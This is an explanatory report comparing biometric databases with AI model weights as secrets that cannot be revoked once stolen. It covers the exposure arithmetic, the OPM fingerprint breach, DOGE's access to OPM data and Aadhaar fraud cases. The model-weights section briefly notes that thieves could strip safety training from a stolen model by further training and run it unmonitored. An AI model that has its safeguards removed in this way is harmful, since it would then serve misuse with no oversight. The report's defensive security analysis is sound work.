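# Protecting secrets that cannot be replaced once stolen: biometric databases and AI model weights

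## What it means for a leak to be permanent

Biometric data are measurements of a person's body or behaviour, such as fingerprints, faces, irises and voices, that a computer can use to recognise that person. Governments collect them for passports and identity cards, and employers for door locks and log-ins. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained artificial intelligence (AI) model, and anyone who has them and suitable computers can run the model. The two have little in common as files, but a leak of either creates a similar problem for the custodian, the organisation that holds the asset and is responsible for keeping it secret. When most digital secrets leak, the custodian cancels the stolen one and issues another, which security engineers call revocation. Revocation mostly fails for fingerprints and model weights, though for different reasons.

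### How revocation limits a theft

A thief who learns a password can log in as its owner for as long as the password stays valid. A password is an example of what the *Glossary* of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls a "long-term authentication secret", one that lets an attacker impersonate the user until someone resets it by hand. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) forbid websites from making users change passwords on a fixed schedule, but require them to force a change when there is evidence of a compromise. After the change, the thief still has the old password but can no longer use it to log in.

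Payment cards work the same way, and the law limits what the customer can lose in the meantime. For US debit cards, Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* explains that a customer who reports the loss within two business days of learning of it owes at most $50. In an example from the CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, a card disappears on Monday, but the countdown starts only when its owner notices on Wednesday. The credit card rule has no such deadline. According to America's Credit Unions' *Credit Card Liability Limits, How Card Issuers Are the Big Loser*, the cardholder owes at most $50 for whatever the thief charged before the issuer was notified. Under both rules, the customer's liability depends on when the issuer is notified, because the issuer can refuse the card from then on.

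A stolen copy can't be recovered, whether or not the secret can be replaced. Revocation still works for a password or card number because it is useful only if a website or bank accepts it, and the website or bank can stop doing so. Revocation therefore requires someone who checks the secret and can reject it, as well as a new secret for the rightful owner. Fingerprints can't be revoked this way because a person can't be issued new ones, and model weights can't because nobody checks them before a thief uses them.

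### What a thief can do with a fingerprint

A biometric system starts with a sample, which is a raw recording of a body feature, such as a fingerprint image or a photograph of a face. Software reduces the sample to a compact set of numbers, which the custodian stores as a template. At the person's next visit, a reader takes a new sample, computes its numbers and compares them with the template. This comparison is called matching.

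The ICO's *Biometric recognition*, guidance from Britain's data protection regulator, points out that two readings of the same finger are never exactly alike. The software therefore estimates how similar they are and accepts anything above a set threshold, which leads to some errors. NIST requires that a system wrongly accept no more than one impostor comparison in 10,000, and recommends that it wrongly reject the right person less than 5% of the time. Passwords must match exactly, so a website can store only a scrambled version of each password and compare scrambled versions. Ordinary scrambling would destroy the resemblance between two readings of one finger, so whoever holds biometric data has to keep something more revealing or use special methods.

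The ICO separates two uses of matching, and the difference is important after a theft. Verification checks a claimed identity by comparing a person with one record, while identification finds out who a person is by comparing them with a whole database.

Impersonation is an attack on verification. The thief makes a fake finger and presents it to the sensor, or bypasses the sensor and feeds a falsified image into the software. Both methods can work, but they have to fool a system that its operator can improve. NIST allows biometrics only in combination with a physical device that the user holds, so under its rules a copied fingerprint is not enough to log in.

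A thief with stolen records and compatible software can privately search the records to put a name to an unknown print or face, without having to fool anybody. The thief can also track people by linking records across databases, and find that the same person appears under different names.

Revocation solves only part of the problem. An employer can stop accepting a stolen fingerprint, but every other organisation that enrolled the same finger will still accept it, and the thief can continue to run private searches. The owner can switch to another finger up to nine times, but has only one face. Some methods make the stored template replaceable, but NIST describes their availability as limited, and they do not change the finger itself.

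A biometric database needs protection even though, as NIST writes, biometric characteristics "do not constitute secrets". Anyone can photograph a face, lift a fingerprint from a glass or capture an iris with a good enough camera, so a thief with one particular target may gain little from a database. But collecting prints from glasses means getting near each person in turn, whereas a stolen database gives a distant thief a whole population's biometrics at once, usually with names attached. NIST recommends matching on the user's own device for a related reason, that central systems have more potential for large-scale attack. A biometric custodian is therefore protecting the collection, and the link between each body and its name, more than any single characteristic.

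### What a thief can do with model weights

Training a model takes computing power, data and engineering effort, and the weights are the result. The US research organisation RAND (2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who takes the weights avoids that expense and, by RAND's account, needs only the computing power to run the model and its architecture, the structure into which the weights fit. RAND put the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three quarters of a word). The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights, and a thief might work it out from them.

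With those in hand, the thief can run the model without an account and without anyone watching, and can also alter it. Commercial models refuse dangerous requests largely because of further training, which more training can undo. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that criminals, who are free of the legal and commercial pressures that restrain the companies, could strip the safeguards from the most capable models in this way. The thief could also resell the model. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting models while they serve users, notes that a competitor could offer a stolen model at negligible extra cost. A rival state might use the model to catch up technologically. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, puts the possible loss at years of technological advantage.

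A company that catches a customer misusing its chatbot can close the account, and it can fix a flaw for every user by updating its own servers. Neither measure affects a stolen copy, which runs without contacting the company. Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights on purpose, provide the best evidence of what this is like. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists the developer's inability to withdraw access or monitor use among their distinctive properties. A stolen model may reach far fewer people than a published one, but its owner has just as little control over it.

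Evidence about actual thefts is limited. *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND, however, counts at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, and arguably two, citing press coverage of Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024.

### Two senses of "irreversible"

People who call a leak irreversible may mean that nobody can recall the copy or that nobody can replace the original, and either can be true without the other.

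| Secret | Can the owner recall the copy? | Can the owner replace the original? | What the old copy does afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Password | No | Yes, at once | Nothing |
| Payment card number | No | Yes, with a new card | Nothing, once the issuer blocks it |
| Fingerprint | No | No | Identifies and tracks its owner; may still open other doors |
| Model weights | No | Yes, by training a new model | Everything it did before |

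The recall column is the same in every row, so it cannot explain why some thefts are worse than others. Fingerprint theft is serious because a person cannot grow new fingerprints. An AI company can train a new model, at great expense, and may well have been planning to. The new model restores the company's product but does not disable the stolen one, which remains just as useful to the thief.

The two kinds of leak also harm different people. When a custodian loses biometric data, the people the data describes live with the consequences. An AI company whose model weights are stolen loses its own property, so it has a commercial reason to guard them, but RAND is concerned that the public would share the harm if the stolen model were dangerous.

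### The exposure sum

A secret that nobody can replace has to survive for as long as it matters. Suppose that in any one year thieves succeed against the custodian with probability p. The custodian gets through one year safely with probability 1 − p, through two years with probability (1 − p)², and through T years with probability (1 − p)^T. The chance of at least one theft over the whole period is therefore

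1 − (1 − p)^T

If the yearly chance of theft, p, is 2% (an illustrative figure, not a measured rate), the chance of a theft is about 4% over 2 years and about 55% over 40 years. To bring the 40-year figure down to 4%, the custodian would have to keep the yearly risk at about 0.1% throughout. Extra copies increase the risk. If three organisations each hold the same fingerprint for 40 years at a 2% yearly risk, and thefts from them are independent, the chance that at least one of them loses it is about 91%.

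The formula assumes that p never changes and that each year is independent of the last, and neither is quite true. The value of p changes as attackers and defenders improve. A custodian with neglected systems this year will probably have them next year too, so thefts are concentrated among careless custodians. If half of all custodians ran no risk and the other half ran a 4% risk each year, the average yearly risk would still be 2%, but only about 40% of custodians would suffer a theft within 40 years, all from the careless half. The formula is useful for comparing a long exposure with a short one, but it is a poor forecast for any particular organisation.

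T is the number of years in which the custodian still holds the secret and a theft would still do harm. For someone fingerprinted at 30, that can easily be 40 years. For model weights it is usually much shorter, because newer models overtake old ones. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* cites estimates that freely downloadable models trail the best closed ones by six months to a year. Two years is therefore a reasonable T for a model's commercial lead. It may be too short for misuse, since a model that can help with an attack can still do so after better models appear.

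The 4% applies to only one model. A company that guards an unbroken line of leading models for 40 years faces the same 55% chance of losing at least one of them, although each stolen model, unlike a stolen fingerprint, becomes outdated.

### What a custodian can do

A custodian has four options: store less, give fewer people and machines access to what it stores, make a stolen copy useless, or limit the harm after a theft.

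The most certain protection is to hold less data, because a deleted record can no longer be stolen. The ICO's *How do we keep biometric data secure?* tells organisations to set retention periods and delete records they no longer need. It also describes matching on the user's device, where the template never leaves the phone and the organisation receives only proof that the match succeeded. An AI company cannot delete the model it sells. It can limit the number of copies, though commercial pressure favours more of them. *CloakLM* describes models in service as spread over rented chips and shared data centres in many places.

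Restricting access lowers p. The restrictions have to cover insiders, including contractors and approved partners as well as employees. Weights are easier to protect than biometric templates in some ways. RAND observes that most work with a model does not require reading the whole file, so a company can put the weights behind an interface that answers queries but resists copying. The files also run to terabytes, which makes exfiltration (moving data out without permission) easier to notice. An engineer can memorize a model's architecture, but not its weights. Templates are small, so their size does not protect them in the same way.

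The usual way to make a stolen copy useless is to encrypt it, which works only if the custodian keeps the keys safe. With biometrics, making stolen copies useless can also conflict with holding less data. The ICO notes that replacing a compromised template without calling everyone back to enrol again requires the original sample, so the custodian has to keep its rawest record to be able to cancel the template. Encrypting a model's stored file is not enough, because the processor has to work with the weights themselves whenever the model runs.

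A custodian must discover a leak before it can limit the harm. The ICO warns that replacing templates helps only if the custodian detects the breach quickly, but a theft can go unnoticed because copying a file leaves the original in place. A biometric custodian that discovers a theft can warn the people affected and stop relying on the stolen prints. An AI company whose weights appear online can ask hosting sites to remove them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that this deters many casual users, but not a determined one who can find another copy. Removal requests do not help if the thief keeps the weights on private machines.

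## The theft of 5.6 million fingerprints from the US Office of Personnel Management

The US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) is the federal government's human resources agency. It held personnel records and files from background investigations of people considered for sensitive government jobs. Many of the investigation files included fingerprints. In March 2015, a year after OPM learned that somebody was taking data from its network, intruders copied the fingerprints of about 5.6 million people.

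The intruders who stole the fingerprints also took the background files of 21.5 million people and the personnel records of 4.2 million current and former employees. Federal Times' *OPM offering too much ID theft coverage, says GAO* (2017) puts the overlap at around 3.6 million people, which makes about 22.1 million victims. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber Intrusion into U.S. Office of Personnel Management* (2015) counts 1.8 million victims who had not applied for government jobs themselves and were mostly the spouses or partners of applicants.

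The thieves also took a background file on everyone whose fingerprints they stole. These files record details such as mental health treatment, drug use and money troubles, so whoever has the fingerprints also has the names and life histories that go with them.

### A year inside the network

Krebs on Security (2016), a security news site, gives the dates from a report by Republican majority staff of the House Oversight Committee, who spent a year investigating the breach. On 20 March 2014 US-CERT, the government's computer emergency team, warned OPM that data was leaving its network. OPM left the intruder in the network at first while it worked with US-CERT to watch the intruder's movements and gather intelligence.

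Meanwhile the intruder copied documents about the systems that held the background investigations, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Timeline of Key Events* (2016). A witness told the committee that some of the documents might contain account names or the names of important machines.

On 7 May a second intruder posed as an employee of KeyPoint, a contractor that carried out background checks for OPM, and logged in with the contractor's OPM credentials. The intruder then installed malware and a backdoor, a hidden way back into a system. OPM was busy with the first intruder and did not notice.

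The first intruder was by then getting close to the background files, and planted software on several database administrators' computers to record what they typed. The Daily Herald's *Missed opportunities to stop OPM cyber breach spelled out* quotes Jeff Wagner, OPM's director of IT security operations, as recalling that the danger of expelling the intruder too early had passed, and "now the risk was becoming having them in too long". On 27 May OPM carried out a clean-up it called the Big Bang, which removed the first intruder but not the second.

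The second intruder reached the background investigation servers in June and copied the files in July and August. That July, OPM responded to press reports about the first intrusion by stating that no personal information had left its network. In December the intruder moved on to a Department of the Interior data centre and took the personnel records OPM kept there. The intruder took the fingerprints last, and the committee tentatively dates that theft to around 26 March 2015.

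OPM discovered the second intruder on 15 April 2015, about three weeks after the fingerprints were stolen. A contractor on its security team had raised the alarm about traffic connected to opmsecurity.org, a web address registered under the name Steve Rogers, Captain America's real name in the comics.

Late detection can still protect data that a thief has not yet copied. The intruder stole the fingerprints more than ten months after the contractor log-in and about seven months after the last theft of background files. OPM could have saved the fingerprints by finding the intruder during those seven months, even though the background files had already been stolen.

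### The missing second factor

The House Oversight Committee's *The OPM Data Breach* (2016) concludes that the breach was preventable. The investigators thought two-factor authentication, which requires something besides a password, such as an identity card, would have cut off the intruder's access. The government had long required its agencies to use it, but 99% of OPM's users needed only a password, according to Nextgov's *Congressional Probe Says OPM Hackers Arrived in 2012* (2016).

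The investigators made this claim with varying confidence. In one passage they wrote that requiring two-factor authentication for remote log-ins in early 2015 "would have precluded continued access by the intruder". In another they wrote that full use of identity cards from the time OPM first learned of the threat "could have significantly delayed or mitigated" the breach. The weaker claim is easier to defend, because a second factor stops someone who has only a stolen password, and this intruder had installed a backdoor in May 2014 and might not have needed to log in again. Two-factor authentication would have been most useful before 7 May 2014. By early 2015 it would have been too late to protect the background files and personnel records, but the fingerprints had not yet been taken.

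The *Cyber Aware Case Study* from ODNI, the office that oversees US intelligence agencies, also concludes that a second factor would have stopped continued access. It is probably not independent evidence, because its wording is very close to the House report's.

Democrats on the committee published a rebuttal that put some of the blame on contractors. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, noted at the time that KeyPoint had reportedly stored OPM credentials improperly. Both accounts can be true. A contractor may have exposed the password, and OPM accepted it without requiring anything else.

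OPM also spent little on cybersecurity. According to an appendix to the House Oversight Committee's report, OPM spent $7 million in fiscal year 2015, the least of the 24 agencies listed, and about the same amount in each of the two years before.

### How 1.1 million became 5.6 million

OPM announced in July 2015 that the intruders had taken about 1.1 million people's fingerprints. On 23 September it raised the figure to 5.6 million. Schumach (2015) explained in *Statement by OPM Press Secretary Sam Schumach on Background Investigations Incident* that OPM and the Department of Defense had found archived records containing fingerprints they had not analysed before, while checking the affected data to prepare for notifying victims. The total number of people whose background files the intruders took remained 21.5 million, because OPM had already included these people in it.

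The increase was therefore a corrected count, not a new theft. For almost eleven weeks, OPM's public figure had been about a fifth of the later one because OPM did not know how many fingerprints its archive contained. An agency that does not know what data it holds cannot tell people what they have lost, and it has probably not decided whether it still needs the data. Schumach did not say how old the archived records were or why OPM had kept them. The Congressional Research Service says the stolen files covered people who had applied for investigations in 2000 or later, so some of the fingerprints may have been up to 15 years old. Deleting any that the government no longer needed would have made the theft smaller.

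### A promise to warn the victims

In the same statement, Schumach said that federal experts considered the ability to misuse fingerprint data "limited" for now, though this could change as technology evolved. A working group would study how adversaries might misuse the prints, now and in the future, and look for ways to prevent it. Its members came from the FBI, the Departments of Homeland Security and Defense, and other parts of the intelligence community. If anyone developed new ways to misuse the prints, the government would give the people affected more information.

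It is unclear whether the group ever reported any findings. Nextgov's *10 years after OPM data breach, identity protection benefits for affected feds*, which reviews the government's response over the decade, mentions none. The group may have reported in secret, since so many of its members were from the intelligence community.

The US government's promise to warn people if their fingerprints were misused would be difficult to keep in any case. A foreign intelligence service that searches the stolen fingerprints on its own computers has good reason to hide it, so the government might never find out. The government would also have to stay in touch with 5.6 million people for the rest of their lives, many of them long after they had left government work.

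### Ten years of identity protection

The help victims received was designed for dealing with identity theft. The government first offered people in the background files three years of services and up to $1 million of insurance. Congress then required ten years and $5 million. The programme, MyIDCare, combined credit monitoring, insurance, scans of criminal marketplaces for stolen data, and help for victims of identity theft. OPM signed two contracts for it with ID Experts (now IDX), the first worth $340 million and the second up to $416 million. Together they could cost $756 million, about 108 times OPM's annual cybersecurity spending in 2015.

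Few victims made insurance claims. BreachExchange's *Few Claims Filed for Post-Data Breach Services*, a mailing-list copy of a news report, gives figures from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress. By GAO's 2019 review, about 3 million people had enrolled in the services, which had cost OPM $361 million, or roughly $120 per enrollee. Enrollees had filed 81 insurance claims, of which the insurer approved 61. About 1% of enrollees had asked for help restoring their identities.

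In 2017 GAO found the $5 million of insurance cover "likely unnecessary", because insurers rarely paid more than a few thousand dollars on a claim. It also pointed out that identity theft services typically miss some kinds of fraud, such as a thief claiming someone else's tax refund or medical care. The 3.6 million people caught in both breaches received duplicate services. In 2019 GAO again asked Congress to consider letting agencies choose the level of insurance.

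Coverage ended for each person ten years after enrolment, and the programme was due to close by 30 September 2026. IDX emailed people whose coverage was ending, warning "you're unprotected" and offering half-price renewals. OPM told Nextgov that it had considered an extension but decided it "would not be a responsible use of taxpayer resources", given the high cost and the very few recent claims. Some victims were angry, including a former employee who objected that the government's negligence had caused the theft and that "China still has that information". Others accepted the decision, including a senior official who thought ten years was enough and that people should watch their own credit.

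In 2022 the government agreed to settle a class action by making $63 million available to people who could show financial hardship from the breach. It paid only $4.8 million, to just over 5,000 people, an average of less than $1,000 each. The remaining $58.2 million went back to the Treasury.

On 3 August 2026 Senator Mark Warner and Eleanor Holmes Norton, the District of Columbia's delegate to the House, introduced a bill to make the protection last for life and reimburse victims for privacy software, according to the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner, Norton, Colleagues Introduce Bill to Give Lifetime Protections to Federal Workers* (2026). The House referred its version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Reducing the Effects of the Cyberattack on OPM Victims Enduring Response* (2026), to three committees the same day, the latest known action on it. CyberScoop's *Lawmakers spring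 to save ID theft services for OPM breach victims* rated the bill's chances as poor. No Republican had sponsored it, although Republicans controlled both chambers, and similar bills had failed in recent years.

OPM and the bill's supporters were largely arguing about different things. The low number of claims is good evidence that the insurance cost too much for what it paid out. It also fits what experts told the Congressional Research Service and others in 2015, that criminals did not seem to have the data. None of it had appeared for sale, and investigators traced the stolen records that sellers passed off as OPM's to other sources. But a foreign government could use the files for decades without causing any insurance claims, so the low number of claims does not show that the danger has passed.

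Credit monitoring does almost nothing to protect people from misuse of their stolen fingerprints. It alerts them when someone borrows money in their name, which takes a name and a Social Security number rather than a fingerprint. Scans of criminal marketplaces might find fingerprints for sale, but not those in a foreign government's private files. None of these services would reveal that someone had used a stolen print to identify a traveller at a border or to make a fake finger. Extending the services for life would protect people from financial fraud for longer, but would not make the stolen fingerprints any harder to misuse. Organisations that use fingerprints could do more by adopting NIST's rule against relying on a print alone.

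### Known and feared consequences for intelligence

US officials did not publicly settle on a culprit in the first weeks, but James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, called China the "leading suspect" in June 2015. The Chinese government called such speculation neither responsible nor scientific. Later accounts widely attribute the theft to hackers working with the Chinese government.

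The best-known consequence is that the CIA withdrew a number of officers from the US embassy in Beijing, according to a September 2015 *Washington Post* report recounted by Krebs on Security. The CIA ran its own background checks instead of using OPM's, so its officers were missing from the stolen files. Anyone with those files and a list of the State Department staff at the embassy could identify possible CIA officers working under cover as diplomats by looking for names that appeared only on the list.

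The officers were withdrawn as a precaution, reportedly because Chinese officials could have identified them from the stolen background files. The fingerprints played no part in the withdrawal, and the reported reason is not evidence that Chinese officials did identify the officers.

The Congressional Research Service reported suspicions that China was using the background files to build a database of federal employees, which it could use to identify officials or approach those with debts and other weaknesses. Some also worried that the intruders had altered records as well as copying them, perhaps to give a clearance to someone who should not have one, but the Service knew of no evidence that they had.

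The main fear was that the fingerprints could expose undercover officials. An officer travelling under a false name still has the same fingerprints. If a border guard takes them and a computer finds a match in the stolen OPM files, the search returns the officer's real name and background investigation. Such a search could also work many years later, against someone who was a junior clerk when OPM collected the prints. The Congressional Research Service also mentioned that someone might sell the fingerprints and that, if the stolen images were of high enough quality, victims might have lasting trouble using their own prints to prove who they are.

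None of these accounts documents anyone using an OPM fingerprint to expose an officer or fool a scanner. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, since both sides would probably keep a successful search secret. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, said "There's no fixing it" and thought the data would remain useful to China until the people in it "age off".

### Access that OPM granted itself

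OPM made many security changes after the breach. It told the House committee that by June 2016 every user had to log in with two-factor authentication, and a new system automatically stopped sensitive data such as Social Security numbers from leaving the network without authorisation. These measures make it harder to get in with a stolen password or to carry data out, but they do not stop the agency's leaders from giving too many people access.

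After President Trump's inauguration in January 2025, OPM opened many of its systems to people working for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body led by Elon Musk. Federal workers and their unions sued that February. On 20 October 2026, federal district judge Denise Cote ruled in New York that OPM had broken the law. FedScoop's *OPM illegally shared millions of employee records with DOGE, federal judge rules* (2026) reports her finding that the government had no credible reason for the access. The government wanted to modernise OPM's technology, but could not explain why this required personal information when earlier modernisation projects had not.

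SC Media's *Federal judge rules OPM access for DOGE personnel was unlawful* (2026) reports that OPM gave 20 people administrator-level permissions although they had not completed the required privacy training. This went against the principle of least privilege, under which each user gets only the access that a task requires. The *Fortune* article *Judge* (Rogelberg, 2026) lists employee records, background checks, medical files and banking information among the data that the government argued DOGE needed, but it does not list fingerprints.

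In *Victory! Court Rules OPM Data Disclosure to DOGE Is Unlawful*, Trujillo (2026), one of the workers' lawyers, identifies two parts of the Privacy Act that OPM violated, one limiting the disclosure of personal records and the other requiring agencies to keep them secure. Two-factor authentication would not have helped here, because the DOGE staff were insiders with accounts OPM had issued, unlike the 2014 intruder, who had to impersonate an insider.

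The government argued that the case no longer mattered. According to the Dispute Index's *OPM's DOGE data access broke the Privacy Act, judge rules* (2026), it said that no DOGE agent still had access to the workers' records and that OPM had found no evidence that anyone extracted the data or shared it improperly. Cote nevertheless found that the same conduct could happen again. She noted that the defendants "barely defend its legality" and relied mostly on what had changed since. The government won on a separate claim that DOGE had exceeded its legal powers.

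Other courts have been more sympathetic to the government. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Opinion and Order* (2025), an earlier ruling by Cote in the same case, records that an appeals court suspended a Maryland judge's limits on DOGE's access to OPM data in April 2025. The Supreme Court lifted similar limits at the Social Security Administration that June. The appeals court later sided with the government in the Maryland case, according to *DOGE Can Maintain Access to Federal Personnel Data, Court Rules*, a news report reposted on the blog The Jackpot. Judge Jay Richardson reasoned that people suffer from knowing that someone is snooping on them in particular, and that broad access to a database does not cause that harm. His argument fits a privacy complaint better than a security one, because each additional administrator account gives an outside thief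 another login to steal, whether or not its holder looks at anyone's file.

OPM's assurance that nobody extracted the data has had little outside scrutiny. Earlier in the case, Cote refused the union's request for more information about how DOGE staff had used the data, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Administration Must Face Lawsuit Over DOGE Data Access*. She has not yet decided on a remedy, but the workers have asked her to order the deletion of any data that left OPM's systems, which would require finding every copy.

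## Aadhaar: insiders and delegated access in India's national biometric database

Aadhaar, India's national identity system, depends on outsiders by design, whereas OPM could have kept DOGE's staff out and carried on working. The Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI), the government body that runs it, holds fingerprints, iris scans and face photographs of more than a billion people. Other organisations enrol most of these people and later ask UIDAI to confirm their identities. The best-documented failures happened among these partners or outside the system altogether, and there is no public evidence that anyone has stolen the central collection of fingerprints.

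### The path of a fingerprint

An Aadhaar number has 12 digits and lasts for life. To get one, a resident of India gives ten fingerprints, two iris scans and a face photograph, and their name, address, gender and date of birth. UIDAI issued the first number in September 2010. The Press Information Bureau's *Aadhaar is the world's largest biometric identity system* (2026), a government statement, counts about 1.34 billion current holders and more than 170 billion identity checks. UIDAI now handles around 100 million checks a day and is preparing for 250 to 300 million, according to IANS's *UIDAI prepares Aadhaar infrastructure for 300 million daily authentications* (2026).

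The Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that the government could require an Aadhaar number for subsidies and welfare, but not for opening a bank account or getting a phone number. Poorer households therefore have little practical choice about enrolling. Burt (2026) reports in *Aadhaar biometrics rule for subsidies effectively makes India's digital ID mandatory* that from 1 October 2026 people must pass a biometric check to get subsidised cooking gas refills.

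UIDAI uses its database for both identification and verification. At enrolment, software compares the new applicant's fingerprints and irises with those of everyone already enrolled, to stop one person from getting two numbers. UIDAI needs a central database for this because it could not search for duplicates among templates that people kept on their own phones or cards. Later checks only compare a fingerprint with the record for the Aadhaar number entered with it.

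*Functioning of Unique Identification Authority of India* (2021), a report by India's Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), the national auditor, describes who handles a fingerprint at each step. The counts in the table come from CAG and date from 2019 to 2021.

| Step | Who handles the fingerprint | What they control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Enrolment centre | An operator working for one of 436 enrolment agencies | The computer that records the print |
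| Central store | UIDAI, its contractor HCL Infosystems and three suppliers of matching software | The systems that hold and search everybody's prints |
| Scanner, at each later check | A shopkeeper, bank agent or official | Which finger, real or fake, touches the sensor |
| Organisation requesting the check | One of 204 banks, phone companies, government departments and others, or a subcontractor | The app that sends the print, which before April 2018 could receive it unencrypted |
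| Relay | One of 27 authentication service agencies | The encrypted request on its way to UIDAI |

UIDAI had 243 staff in March 2021, most of them on loan from other government departments. It needed partners to enrol a billion people, and it could not supervise all of those partners closely.

### A login for 500 rupees

In January 2018 Rachna Khaira, a reporter for the Chandigarh newspaper *The Tribune*, bought access to Aadhaar records. She contacted a seller on WhatsApp under a false name at 12:30 pm and paid 500 rupees, about 6.5 euros, at 12:48. A minute later she received an email appointing her an "Enrolment Agency Administrator", and by 12:50 she had a working login. She could enter any Aadhaar number and see the holder's name, address, photograph, phone number and email address. For another 300 rupees the sellers installed software that printed anyone's Aadhaar card.

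The email suggests that someone who could create accounts was selling them. Khaira received her own account, whereas the OPM intruder had to log in as an existing contractor. Two-factor authentication would not have kept her out, because the seller could have registered her phone as the second factor. To stop her, UIDAI would have had to limit who could create accounts, or notice that a new administrator was looking up strangers.

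The sellers had targeted more than 300,000 operators of village computer kiosks, who had lost their Aadhaar work when the government restricted enrolment to post offices and certain banks. Khaira wrote that more than 100,000 of these operators were suspected of gaining access, but she gave no count to support this.

A regional UIDAI official told Khaira that only he and his director-general should have had such a login in Punjab, and called the access "a major national security breach". IBTimes India's *Over 1 billion Aadhaar details reportedly sold* (2018) reports that UIDAI dismissed her article as "a case of misreporting". UIDAI said that no biometric data had leaked, but acknowledged that people had misused a search facility meant for officials helping residents who had lost their enrolment slips. The two sides largely agreed on what had happened but disagreed over whether to call it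 a breach. Reporters Without Borders' *Indian reporter charged after exposing trafficking in confidential data* (2018) adds that a government agency brought a complaint against Khaira and her newspaper, accusing them of offences including impersonation and cheating.

UIDAI's assurance about biometric data also leaves out the photographs. CAG lists the facial photograph among the biometric data UIDAI collects, and UIDAI now uses face matching to verify identities. Nobody has established whether the pictures Khaira saw were sharp enough for this.

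### Altered enrolment software

HuffPost India's *UIDAI's Aadhaar Software Hacked, ID Database Compromised, Experts Confirm* (2018) described tampering that put false information into the database rather than taking data out. In 2010 UIDAI let private agencies enrol people, to speed up enrolment, and hired the Bengaluru company Mindtree to write the software. UIDAI could have kept the program on its own servers and had operators log in over the web. B. Regunath, who led Mindtree's team, said that internet connections were too poor for this in much of the country, where some centres needed generators just to turn on the lights. The operators therefore ran the program on their own computers, where they could modify it.

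Mindtree's safeguards required operators to log in with their own fingerprint or iris, on a laptop registered with UIDAI, and a GPS receiver had to show that they were at an authorised centre. By early 2017 a patch that defeated these checks was circulating among operators. Sellers on WhatsApp offered it for as little as 2,500 rupees (around $35), and operators installed it by copying one folder over another. The patched program no longer required the operator's fingerprint or checked the location, and its iris check was loose enough to accept a high-resolution photograph. It also let one operator be logged in on several machines at once.

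The motive seems to have been money. Bharat Bhushan Gupta, a former operator, said that operators earned only 30 rupees per enrolment and that many used the patch to enrol people privately for 100 to 500 rupees.

UIDAI rejected the story. It argued that the software encrypted residents' data at the moment of capture and that no operator could create or update a record without the resident taking part, according to Firstpost's *UIDAI dismisses reports about the alleged hack of Aadhaar enrolment software* (2018). HuffPost India published a rebuttal, *UIDAI Aadhaar Hack* (2018), in which it stood by the specialists who had examined the patch. One of them, the computer scientist Dan Wallach of Rice University, had said that creating new entries this way was feasible.

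UIDAI's argument is strongest for people trying to enrol twice, because the central search for duplicates ran on UIDAI's servers, where the patch could not affect it. The search still missed some duplicates, since CAG found that UIDAI had cancelled about 475,000 duplicate numbers by November 2019. It also could not stop someone from enrolling for the first time under a false name. Nobody knows how many false records resulted, and HuffPost India could not establish how many centres used the patch.

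UIDAI did act against dishonest enrolment centres. In 2017 it said it had blacklisted 49,000 of them for violations, and in February 2018 it ended its contracts with the village kiosks, which had enrolled 180 million people. UIDAI revoked these centres' access in the usual sense, by no longer accepting what they sent. Some out-of-work operators told HuffPost India that they got round the ban by preparing enrolments with the patched program and paying contacts at authorised centres to complete them.

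### Fingerprints from land deeds

The Aadhaar Enabled Payment System (AePS) lets people withdraw cash through a local agent with an Aadhaar number and a fingerprint. Thieves who targeted it with stolen fingerprints got many of them from public documents. MSC's *Frauds the Achilles heel of AePS transactions* (2025) notes that most users have low or moderate incomes and little familiarity with payment technology, which makes them easier to defraud.

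Indian land deeds can carry the parties' thumbprints, and some state governments put deeds online. In a 2022 case, police near Hyderabad said that a gang had downloaded deeds from the Andhra Pradesh registration website and collected the names, Aadhaar numbers and fingerprints of more than 10,000 people. The gang copied the prints using heat, a chemical and a polymer sheet, and police seized 2,500 copies, according to Biometric Update's *Gang spoofing fingerprint biometrics busted by India's Cyberabad police*. Other fraudsters have made copies from silicone. A year before the Hyderabad case, police seized 220 cloned fingerprints and 2,078 copies of registry documents from another gang, according to Biometric Update's *Indian police nab biometric spoofing gang*.

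A fraudster with a fake finger also needs a scanner and a way to collect the money. The Tribune's *Online fraud cases with cloned fingerprints on rise*, citing police in the northern state of Haryana, explains that the fraudsters first checked whether an Aadhaar number was linked to a bank account. They then opened an account on a payment platform with forged documents, logged in to its app and pressed the rubber fingerprint to a scanner themselves, with no need for an honest agent who might notice the fake. Haryana's police counted 468 such complaints, The Tribune reported. In Kolkata, three police units recorded 37 cases in one August, according to BOOM's *Land deeds a new tool in the hands of scammers*.

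A phone shop owner in Telangana used fake fingerprints to activate 6,000 SIM cards so that he could earn commission. Each request to UIDAI looked genuine by itself, and Commsrisk's *Dealer Commits Fraud Using Fake Fingerprints* says that he was caught only because the agency noticed an unusual number of them.

UIDAI told parliament in July 2023 that nobody had reported any cloning of Aadhaar data, according to the Indian Ministry of Finance's *Aadhaar-enabled Payment System* (2023). That fits the police accounts, in which the prints came from land registries, not from UIDAI's own records. But the fake fingerprints worked because banks accepted a matching print as permission to withdraw money. A bank that does so relies on every office that has taken the customer's thumbprint to keep it secret, including offices that published it.

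### The central store and the national auditor

The Indian government maintains that no breach of Aadhaar holders' data has ever occurred "from the UIDAI database", as a minister told parliament on 17 December 2025 (Press Information Bureau, 2025). None of the frauds described above shows that fingerprints or iris scans were stolen from that database. When leaked personal data surfaced in October 2023, the samples purported to come from the Indian Council of Medical Research, a separate government body, according to a parliamentary reply (Rajya Sabha, 2023).

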